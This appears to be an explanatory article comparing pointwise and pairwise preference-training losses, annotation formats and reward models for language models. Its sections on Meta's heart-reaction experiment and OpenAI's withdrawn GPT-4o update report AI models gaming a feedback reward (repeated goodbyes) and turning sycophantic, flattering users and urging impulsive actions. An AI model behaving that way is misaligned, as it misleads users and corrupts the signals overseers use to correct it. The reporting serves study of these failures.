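# Training language models on good and bad replies: likelihood-based and pairwise preference objectives compared

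## Labelled replies, likelihoods and the two families of loss

A large language model writes text by predicting what comes next. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text (pretraining), then to imitate example answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). Usually, people or other programs then judge replies, and the developers adjust the model to fit those judgements. The best-known form of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits RLHF with much of ChatGPT's success.

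A judge can label a single reply good or bad, or compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The loss functions that training minimises also fall into two families. Some raise or lower the probability of each labelled reply separately, while others use only the difference between the scores of two replies. The choice between the families depends on a few quantities.

### The probability of a reply

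Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole reply y is the product of these, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here π is the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over replies. Products of many numbers below 1 become tiny very quickly, so practitioners take natural logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

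log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the reply's log-probability. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the reply. If a reply has 20 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of about 0.135, or −2 on the log scale, the reply's log-probability is −40 and its probability is about four in a billion billion. Even a very sensible reply has a tiny probability because there are so many possible replies. The useful information comes from comparing two replies, or the same reply before and after training. A difference of 1 in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

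Long replies get low log-probabilities because each extra token adds another negative number to the sum. Some methods therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the result is no longer strictly a probability. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard pairwise loss, uses the plain sum.

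Maximum likelihood training means choosing the model's parameters to make the observed data as probable as possible. For one prompt and one reply the loss is −log π(y | x), so the reply above has a loss of 40, and a training step that lowers the loss to 39 makes the reply 2.7 times as likely. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use this loss. Apart from the data, the main difference in fine-tuning is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write replies and not users' questions. Bad replies are not useful for this kind of training, because minimizing the loss on a piece of text can only make that text more likely.

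### The reference model and the KL divergence

Training on judgements starts from a model that already writes fluently, and careless training can ruin that fluency. Most methods therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model π_ref, and measure change against it. The reference model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. In TRL, Hugging Face's widely used open-source training library, the default is the model as it was when training began, according to the *DPO Trainer* documentation.

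The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence puts the overall distance between the two models into one number:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible replies y. It is the average, over replies the policy writes, of the log of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. If only two replies were possible, and the reference model gave each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gave them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. The divergence is zero when the models agree and positive otherwise. Each log-ratio is weighted by the policy's probability, so a reply that the policy now almost never writes contributes almost nothing.

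RLHF in its original form maximises the average reward of the policy's replies minus a penalty of β times this divergence. The reward is a score from a separate model trained on human preferences. The constant β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

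### Two data formats

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the guide to what TRL's training programs accept, illustrates both kinds of feedback with the prompt "The sky is". A preference pair holds the prompt, a chosen reply (" blue.") and a rejected reply (" green."). The other format, which the guide calls "unpaired preference", holds the prompt, a single reply (" blue.") and a binary label, true or false, for that reply alone.

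A developer can always split a pair into two labelled replies by marking the chosen one good and the rejected one bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) did this in *KTO* to turn n pairs into 2n examples for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), their loss for binary labels. Turning labelled replies into pairs is harder, because a collection of thumbs-up and thumbs-down records may contain only one reply per prompt, with nothing to pair it with. Hugging Face's guide offers a conversion from pairs to single labels but not the reverse.

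### Two families of loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses that train the policy directly on judged replies, and sorted them by whether the loss depends on the gap between two replies. Four do and four do not. They call the second group "pointwise"; "likelihood-based" describes the same idea by what the loss acts on. Perhaps the simplest member has two terms:

loss = −log π(good reply) − log(1 − π(bad reply))

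The first term is the fine-tuning loss again. The second, known as an unlikelihood loss, shrinks as the bad reply becomes less likely. Each term depends on only one reply, so the good and bad replies need not answer the same prompt, and a dataset could contain many more of one than the other.

A pairwise loss has one term with both replies inside it:

loss = −log σ(score of good reply − score of bad reply)

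The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at 0, 0.88 at 2 and 0.12 at −2. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the good reply's score is higher by 2.

Adding the same amount to both replies' scores distinguishes the two families. It changes the likelihood-based loss, because each reply's probability changes, but not the pairwise loss, where the amount cancels in the subtraction. Most of the later differences between the two families result from this property.

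Developers can use paired data with either family of loss, and Gorbatovski and colleagues trained all eight losses on the same pairs. Binary labels are more restrictive, because a pairwise loss cannot use a reply that lacks a partner. Some losses that take binary labels, including KTO and Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), score each reply by how far its probability has moved from the reference model's.

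### Whose likelihood?

The name "likelihood-based" invites a misunderstanding, because pairwise training maximises a likelihood too. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, such as tasting wines two at a time. Each reply has a reward r, a number that stands for its quality, and the chance that a judge prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

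P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = e^(r(x, y₁)) / (e^(r(x, y₁)) + e^(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

If ten judges compare two replies and seven prefer the first, the observed frequency is 0.7. The maximum likelihood estimate of the reward difference, the value that makes this outcome most probable, is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The votes do not determine the individual rewards, since 0.85 and 0 fit as well as 100.85 and 100.

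With one recorded choice per pair, fitting the rewards by maximum likelihood means minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), which is the pairwise loss from above. So Rafailov and colleagues can accurately describe DPO as "a single maximum likelihood objective", and Ethayarajh and colleagues can describe existing preference methods as "maximizing the log-likelihood of preferences". Both phrases refer to the probability that a judge would prefer one reply to the other, whereas "likelihood-based objective" refers to the probability that the model writes a given reply. The probability of the preference can rise while the model becomes less likely to write both replies.

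### Implied reward and margin

The rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula could come from a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the policy can supply them itself, through a quantity that needs only the two log-probabilities of a reply:

implied reward = β × [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The implied reward is positive if training has made the reply more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if less likely. Treating this quantity as a reward is justified because, for the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective above, it equals the true reward apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the margin, which is the good reply's implied reward minus the bad reply's for the same prompt. DPO minimises −log σ(margin), where σ is the logistic function.

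Suppose a prompt has one good reply and one bad one, and the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −38. After some training, the policy gives them −42 and −46. Beta is 0.1, the default in TRL.

| | Good reply | Bad reply | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −40 | −38 | −2 |
| Log-probability, after training | −42 | −46 | 4 |
| Change | −2 | −8 | 6 |
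| Implied reward (change × 0.1) | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 (the margin) |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are the same, so both implied rewards and the margin are zero, even though the model is about seven times as likely to write the bad reply as the good one. The margin measures change since the start of training, so it can be positive while the bad reply is still more likely, if the gap has narrowed. In this example, the good reply is now about 55 times as likely as the bad one.

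The pairwise loss has improved from 0.69 to 0.44, as the Bradley–Terry probability of the correct preference has risen from 0.5 to 0.65. The simple likelihood-based loss, however, has got worse. Its first term has risen from 40 to 42 because the good reply is now about seven times less likely. Its second term was already practically zero, because the whole bad reply had a probability of only e^(−38), so the large fall in that probability barely lowers the loss.

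A different training run might have ended with log-probabilities of −38 for the good reply and −42 for the bad one. The implied rewards would then be 0.2 and −0.4. The margin would again be 0.6 and the DPO loss 0.44, even though this time the good reply would have become more likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes more generally that the loss does not directly constrain the absolute likelihoods of the two replies, or how probability is distributed among all other replies.

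In practice, both replies often lose probability during DPO training. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) records a DPO run with GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, on 100 preference pairs from the public HH-RLHF dataset. After the first pass through the data, the average log-probabilities were −247.2 for the preferred replies and −258.9 for the rejected ones. After 100 passes they were −280.5 and −334.5, and after 1,000 passes −308.3 and −436.9. The gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6 even as the preferred replies became less likely. Developers normally use far less repetition than a thousand passes over a hundred pairs, so the size of the fall is a poor guide to ordinary training. But Lambert's textbook treats the joint fall as one of DPO's core issues, and Hugging Face tells users that DPO typically widens the margin more by suppressing the rejected reply than by raising the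 preferred one.

When both labelled replies become less likely, the probability they lose goes to replies that nobody labelled, because a model's probabilities over all replies add up to 1. Some of those replies may be better ways of giving the good answer, and others may be worse than the bad reply. The fall may be harmless in the worked example, where the model had almost no chance of writing the good reply word for word before or after training. But the margin of 0.6 is the same wherever the lost probability goes, so it doesn't show whether the model has improved. Lambert writes that the practical effect of the fall is not well known.

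## Collecting the labels: judging one reply or comparing two

A developer can rerun training with a different loss on the same data, but has to pay the judges again to get labels in a different format. The developer therefore chooses early whether judges will assess single replies or compare two. Many studies of this choice have judges rate single replies on a scale, such as 1 to 7, instead of labelling them good or bad. Ratings can be converted to good-or-bad labels by picking a cut-off.

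### What each format asks of the judge

Judges who label a single reply good or bad must decide what is good enough, and some are stricter than others. Comparing two replies reduces this problem, because a strict judge and a lenient one can still agree on which is better. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, trace the comparison method to psychometric work from 1927. The method is based on the assumption that people compare two things more reliably than they assess each on its own.

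A comparison doesn't record how good either reply was, but comparing two replies is easier than scoring one when there is no obvious standard. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, give the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare, which is hard to score on a scale. They suggest that a binary label may be more helpful for a step in a mathematical proof, which is either right or wrong.

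Comparing two replies also requires the judge to weigh more considerations. If one translation is more accurate and the other reads better, the judge has to decide which matters more. Song and colleagues suspect that this extra effort makes judges less consistent, and judges using their side-by-side formats agreed most on the shortest passages.

A judge who is short of time may also miss the difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes pairs that are hard because the replies are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Both kinds produce votes near 50–50, and the Bradley–Terry model treats both as a small difference in reward. In Xing's model, the number of votes needed to find the better reply grows with the inverse square of the judges' attention, so halving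 their attention quadruples the votes needed. Labels on single replies probably have the same problem, because a judge who overlooks an error when comparing two replies is likely to overlook it when judging one.

### Cost

Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons from an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, or about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. Comparisons cost more partly because the researchers ran each one twice, swapping the order of the replies, to cancel any tendency to favour the first or second position. They also paid human judges $1,000 for 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, but did not report the cost of each format separately.

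The number of judgements can matter more than the price of each. Five replies to one prompt need five ratings but form ten pairs, and k replies form k(k − 1)/2 pairs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons, even though the experts saw only half of the possible pairs. This is a problem for anyone who wants a full ranking of many items, but a developer who only wants training pairs needs just two replies and one comparison per prompt. The judge then reads the same two replies in either format, so the cost is probably similar.

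Song and colleagues estimate that plain comparison costs about a third less than the usual way of assessing translations, in which professional translators mark each error with its type and severity. Marking errors this way is much more work than pressing a thumbs-up button, so the estimate can't be used to judge the cost of binary labels.

### Agreement between judges

The experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. Zhao and colleagues measured a Kendall's W of 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and quality. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers used the same number of judgements for both formats.

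The gain was much smaller for translations. Song and colleagues had the same three professional translators assess each text in both formats, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha rose from 0.218 with single translations to 0.238 with comparisons for Chinese to English, and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. When the translators saw two translations side by side and marked the errors in each, it reached 0.251 and 0.359 respectively. Seeing a second text seems to help even if the judge still has to assess each one. All these figures are low, partly because the researchers deliberately chose translation systems of similar quality.

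Reported agreement also depends heavily on cleaning. For the Nvidia dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people compare each pair of replies on a six-step scale. Raw agreement was 0.489 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect. The team then kept the three closest votes on each pair and dropped pairs where those votes were still far apart or averaged near zero. Agreement rose to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the dataset's earlier helpfulness ratings. Discarding dissenting votes is bound to raise agreement, and dropping pairs removes the ones people find hardest.

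### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Rating replies one at a time often gives different results from comparing them in pairs, which suggests that the two formats don't measure the same thing. Bansal and colleagues tested this on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model. One group of 13 crowd workers rated single replies from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 compared the replies in each pair, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item. The researchers then turned the ratings into comparisons by checking which reply had scored higher. They did the same with GPT-3.5 as the judge on 42,000 pairs. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs with human judges and 58% with GPT-3.5.

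| Result for a pair | Crowd workers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same reply | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Ratings tie, comparison has a winner | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Ratings differ, comparison is a tie | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| The formats favour opposite replies | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involves a tie in one format. Reversals, where the winner changes between formats, make up 14.2% of the human pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both formats had a winner. Some reversals would occur even without a change of format, because people disagree with each other. A fourth worker's comparison matched the verdict of the other three only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when just one side called a tie. The two formats also used different workers, and the disagreements were concentrated in pairs of similar quality.

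Whether judges rate one reply or compare two seems to change what they care about. In one case, workers comparing two replies preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while workers rating replies one at a time marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Bansal and colleagues also collected 1-to-7 ratings with both replies in view. These disagreed with the ratings of replies seen alone in 58% of 500 comparisons, so much of the effect may come from seeing the second reply.

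The problem remains even when the same people use both formats. In the study by Song and colleagues, translators ordered only about 55% of translation pairs the same way when comparing them as when marking errors. Comparison produced more ties here (16–19%, against 7% for marking errors) because its scale was coarser than the error scores. A good-or-bad label is coarser still, so any two replies with the same label are tied.

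Such ties can hide real preferences. The HelpSteer2 annotators rated both replies and then compared them in one sitting, which encourages consistency, and the difference in ratings correlated at 0.90 with the preference. Yet Wang and colleagues found that when two replies had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. AI judges also often give tied ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the reply that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and rated the two replies equally in about 42%. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores and comparisons of Llama-3.1-70B conflicted in 23.3% of pairs, counting ties. Its method reduced this to 14.9%, partly by using a finer scale and averaging over the model's probabilities for each score.

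Sometimes two replies deserve a tie, but comparing them directly appears to magnify small differences, whether or not those differences matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave four AI judges pairs of replies that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the judges scored each reply separately, 85–93% of the pairs got identical scores. When they compared the replies directly, they called only 2–7% of the pairs ties and often favoured replies with an assertive, wordy or flattering style, although their instructions were to assess only the formatting. In another test, the researchers rewrote a judge's lower-ranked reply in one of these styles, which flipped about 35% of comparisons but only 9% of the results from single scores. The judges were open models from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected by style.

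The format also affects how good the trained model looks. Bansal and colleagues trained one scoring model on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. People then judged the chosen replies against those of a fixed rival model. When people compared replies, the scorer trained on comparisons raised the win rate from 33.9% to 45.1%, and the scorer trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%. The gains were about equal, at 4.3 and 5 points, when people rated replies instead. Testing only in the format used for training may therefore overstate the benefit.

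### Reactions from users

Chatbot users supply binary labels for free when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They normally see one reply to each prompt, so the labels are unpaired. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained on clicks in a phone assistant with over 150 million monthly users, and in *ToolRec* they call it impractical to collect paired data for identical inputs in a live service.

A popular service can gather a huge number of reactions, but each user gives few. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot. In the coding assistant studied in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users produced about 36,000 turns in nine weeks, and the thumbs buttons yielded far less data than automatic analysis of users' messages. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026) reported that explaining what is wrong with a reply is hard, and one said they don't often give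 AI feedback. Users can press a button without explaining, but then the developer doesn't learn why they liked or disliked the reply. Follow-up messages sometimes contain the reason, though *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes them as a noisy signal for training.

The users who react are also not a random sample, and neither are the prompts. Hearts in Meta's chatbot are concentrated in emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. In the coding assistant, strongly negative turns were about seven times as common as strongly positive ones (0.2% against 0.03%). The products and signals differ, so these examples only illustrate the unevenness. Suppose one service gets most of its praise for personal writing and most of its complaints for code. A model could then fit many of the labels by learning that poems are good and programs are bad, without learning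 what makes a better poem or program. Reweighting the labels can reduce this problem.

A lack of feedback is even harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues count a set of suggested queries as good if the user clicks any of them and as bad otherwise, but users who rarely click usually ignore suggestions whatever their quality. So they give less weight to these users' non-clicks and more to their rare clicks. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) met a similar problem in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, where they adapted a model to one person. If that person's writing is treated as good and other people's as bad, the model learns to avoid the many qualities of other people's writing that the person also wants. So they instead treat other people's writing as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad, and subtract an estimate of the good part from the penalty.

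### Meta's test of training on hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta model on the Love reaction, a heart that users can attach to a reply. They chose it over thumbs-up because it was more closely associated with users staying. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who like the chatbot may simply react more and stay longer.

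The researchers assembled a million replies, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and trained a classifier to predict the heart. A label of 0 means that the user did not react, so it covers excellent replies as well as terrible ones. The researchers then used the classifier's score as a reward in training a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They trained three versions, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted heart.

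In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% with the weight of 0.1 and by 28% with the weight of 0.3. The larger gain raises the rate from 1 to about 1.28 replies per 1,000. The smaller gain is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the team assigned whole users to each version but calculated significance as if every prompt were independent.

Other qualities got worse. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4% and 16% in the two versions, and the rate of safety violations in testing rose from 11.4% to almost 13% in both. The models became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often, with "bye" appearing in 0.72% of the baseline's replies, 2.0% with the weight of 0.1 and 2.8% with the weight of 0.3. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so saying goodbye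 is an easy way to get a high score. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still typing. The classifier also penalised some justified refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

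The company's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial separately but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The first public account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a simpler explanation: "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

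Nobody outside the company can tell from this how much harm the thumbs data did. But user feedback was also part of the reason testing didn't prevent the problem. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and tracked measures including thumbs ratings. These users seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI still considers thumbs data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

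Meta and OpenAI both turned the reactions into a reward rather than applying a likelihood-based loss to them directly. But the bias is in the labels, so a model trained with a different loss would probably learn it too.

### Converting one format into the other

Developers often have labels in one format and want to use a loss that needs the other. The usual way to split a pair into single labels is to mark the winner good and the loser bad. The table does this for six invented replies to three prompts, and also shows the label a careful judge would give each reply alone.

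| Prompt | Reply | Comparison | Label after splitting | Label when judged alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra. | Preferred | Good | Good |
| | Sydney. | Rejected | Bad | Bad |
| Thank a colleague in one line. | Thanks for staying late to fix the report. | Preferred | Good | Good |
| | Thanks for your help. | Rejected | Bad | Good |
| Can I mix bleach and ammonia? | Yes, if you open a window. | Preferred | Good | Bad |
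| | Yes. | Rejected | Bad | Bad |

Splitting the pairs gets four of the six labels right. It treats every winner as acceptable and every loser as unacceptable, and here that mislabels one winner and one loser. The mistake about bleach is more serious because mixing bleach with ammonia releases toxic gas, and a likelihood-based loss would now train the model to recommend doing so near an open window. The original pair is safer only in that it doesn't label this reply as good. A pairwise loss would still train the model to favour it over "Yes."

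HelpSteer2 annotators could choose "Neither response is valid" when both replies were bad. Wang and colleagues excluded these votes because they don't show which reply is better. With binary labels, each vote would have provided two examples of bad replies.

Splitting pairs into individually labelled replies preserves most of the information about which reply is better. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of preference pairs, kept one reply from each pair at random, and labelled it good if it had won and bad if it had lost. A scoring model trained on these labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply in new pairs than one trained on the full pairs with the usual pairwise loss. The test measured only whether the model ranked the two replies correctly, so it couldn't show whether the replies labelled good were acceptable.

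Going the other way, a developer can build a pair only from a good and a bad reply to the same prompt.

| Prompt | Labels when judged alone | Pair built from the labels | Pair from a direct comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Good, bad | Canberra over Sydney | Canberra over Sydney |
| Thanks to a colleague | Good, good | None | The specific thanks over the general one |
| Bleach and ammonia | Bad, bad | None | "Yes, if you open a window" over "Yes" |

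Labels on single replies yield a pair only when a prompt has both a good reply and a bad one. If a share p of replies is good, and the two replies to a prompt are independent, the chance of this is 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. About 80% of the Alpaca replies in the study by Bansal and colleagues scored above 4 out of 7. With 4 as the cut-off, about 32% of prompts with two replies would yield a pair, so about six labels would produce one pair and four of them would go unused. The real share would probably be lower, since easy prompts tend to get two good replies and hard prompts two bad ones. With five replies per prompt, the same calculation gives 67%.

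User reactions usually yield no pairs. Pairing a praised poem with a criticised program wouldn't help, because the two answer different prompts and the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt would no longer cancel. Detailed ratings leave fewer replies unpaired than binary labels do, since a reply rated 5 can be paired with one rated 4 for the same prompt. But in early experiments, Wang and colleagues got comparatively weak results from pairs built this way. They suspect that people have different expectations when rating replies than when comparing them.

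A developer commissioning new labels can ask judges both to compare two replies and to label each one separately. Judges have to read both replies to compare them anyway, so labeling each one for quality or safety probably adds little time, and those labels would have caught both replies about bleach. The extra labels may not be needed for every item. Zhao and colleagues used only the ratings on which their experts closely agreed, as fixed points for converting comparisons into scores from 1 to 5. The scores from two conversion methods differed by an average of 0.16 points with these fixed points and 0.28 without them.

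## What each kind of label can teach a model that scores replies

A reward model, or scorer, takes a prompt and a reply and outputs a number. Developers use scorers to supply the reward in RLHF, to pick the best of several replies, or to decide whether a reply is good enough to show a user. Picking the best reply only requires ranking the replies correctly, but deciding whether to show it also requires a cut-off score for "good enough". Comparisons are usually the cheaper way to learn the ranking, but they don't determine the cut-off, which labels on single replies can supply.

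### Pairs do not fix the level of the scores

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to both leaves it unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, proves this and concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt. Collecting more pairs does not determine the zero level, because the original and shifted rewards predict the same votes on every pair of replies to the same prompt. The constant also cancels in DPO's loss.

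Labels on single replies do depend on the level of the reward. Suppose judges label a reply with reward r as good with probability σ(r). A reply with reward 0 is then at their threshold and gets a good label half the time. The table shows two prompts with two replies each.

| Reply | Reward | Chance of beating the other reply | Chance of a good label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first reply | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
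| Prompt A, second reply | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Prompt B, first reply | −1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Prompt B, second reply | −2 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Prompt A is like the request for a thank-you line in the previous section, where both replies were fine. Prompt B is like the question about bleach, where both were bad. The comparisons give 0.73 for both prompts, so a developer who has only comparisons can't tell the two situations apart, but one who has the labels easily can.

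A scorer trained on pairs gives every reply a number, but the level of that number depends on the scorer's starting weights and how it generalises, and the votes provide no check on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that such a score is not the probability that a reply is correct, and that uses such as blocking unsafe replies need an extra calibration step. Calibration requires some replies whose absolute quality is known.

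Accuracy on single replies carries over to pairs. If each score is within 0.1 of its true value, the difference between two scores is within 0.2 of the true difference. The reverse isn't true, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences unchanged. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves a version of the first result for averages, showing that reducing the mean squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted preferences.

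Good or bad labels set the zero point of the reward scale, but that point reflects only the judges' own standard. If a developer tells judges to be stricter, they will label fewer of the same replies good, and the scorer will learn lower rewards for those replies.

### How many judgements it takes to learn a gap

Suppose a developer wants to estimate how much better the first reply to prompt A is than the second. The true gap is 1. The developer could collect n good-or-bad labels on each reply, or ask n judges to compare the two. Judges read 2n replies either way.

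In both cases the developer takes the share p of favourable votes and converts it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the logistic function. With n independent votes, the share has variance p(1 − p)/n. For large n, the log-odds then have a variance of about 1/(n × p(1 − p)), which is smallest when the votes split evenly and grows as they become one-sided. With labels, the developer estimates each reward separately and subtracts, so the two variances add up:

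variance from labels ≈ 1/(n × 0.88 × 0.12) + 1/(n × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 9.5/n + 5.1/n = 14.6/n

variance from comparisons ≈ 1/(n × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 5.1/n

Comparisons are nearly three times as efficient here. Estimating the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,460 labels on each reply, or about 510 comparisons. But the labels can also be used to estimate the average reward of the two replies, which comparisons can't do, however many are collected. With n labels on each reply, the variance of that estimate is about 3.7/n.

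The ratio depends heavily on where the replies lie relative to the threshold.

| True rewards | Variance of the gap, n labels on each reply | Variance of the gap, n comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 8.5/n | 5.1/n |
| 2 and 1 | 14.6/n | 5.1/n |
| 5 and 4 | 207/n | 5.1/n |
| 2 and −2 | 19.0/n | 56.6/n |

When both replies are excellent, judges label both good nearly every time, so detecting that one is better takes a huge number of labels. This matters for developers of strong models, whose replies are mostly acceptable. In the last row, the replies are on opposite sides of the threshold, and labels are about three times as efficient as votes. Almost every judge prefers the first reply, so the votes show which reply is better but little about how much better. If the threshold is midway between the two replies, labels become more efficient than votes once the gap exceeds about 2.1.

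These figures assume that both kinds of judgement are equally noisy. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain the noise in a comparison by assuming that each judge adds a personal bias to the true reward of each reply and picks the reply with the higher total. The Bradley–Terry model follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution.

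A judge's general leniency cancels out in a comparison. But if the biases on the two replies are unrelated, a comparison contains two errors instead of one. It would then be about 1.4 times as noisy as a label, and the variance for rewards 2 and 1 would rise from 5.1/n to about 9/n, still below the 14.6/n for labels. Comparisons would lose their advantage in this example only if they were more than about 1.8 times as noisy as labels.

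The evidence on noise mostly favours comparisons, as it did for the paintings and translations in the previous section. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which single numerical scores were often significantly noisier than single comparisons. The follow-up *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) uses this result to argue that scores don't necessarily contain as much information as comparisons. Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher, but the experiments showed that a comparison made this way is often noisier than one a judge makes directly. These studies used numerical scores, so they don't directly measure the noise in good-or-bad labels.

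A further weakness of labels is that they reveal the gap between two good replies only when judges differ or make mistakes. If every judge applied the same threshold perfectly, both replies to prompt A would always get a good label. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) examines noise-free ratings from users whose thresholds differ and are unknown. A user's ratings then reveal the order of two items only if one of that user's thresholds lies between them. In this setting, producing a fine-grained ranking still takes far more ratings than comparisons.

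### When the level of a prompt is a nuisance

The level of a prompt's rewards matters for deciding whether to show a reply, but it is irrelevant to picking the best reply and can even make that choice harder. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for numerical rewards, such as ratings or scores from an automatic checker. In its setting, the developer already has a reward for each of several replies to every prompt and only has to choose how to train on these rewards.

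They compare two squared losses, where f is the scorer and r is the observed reward:

value regression: average of [f(x, y) − r]²

value-difference regression: average of [(f(x, y₁) − f(x, y₂)) − (r₁ − r₂)]²

The first fits each reward, and the second fits the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Lee and colleagues assume the true reward is f\*(x, y) + b(x). The scorer can represent f\*, but b can be any function of the prompt, including one the scorer can't represent.

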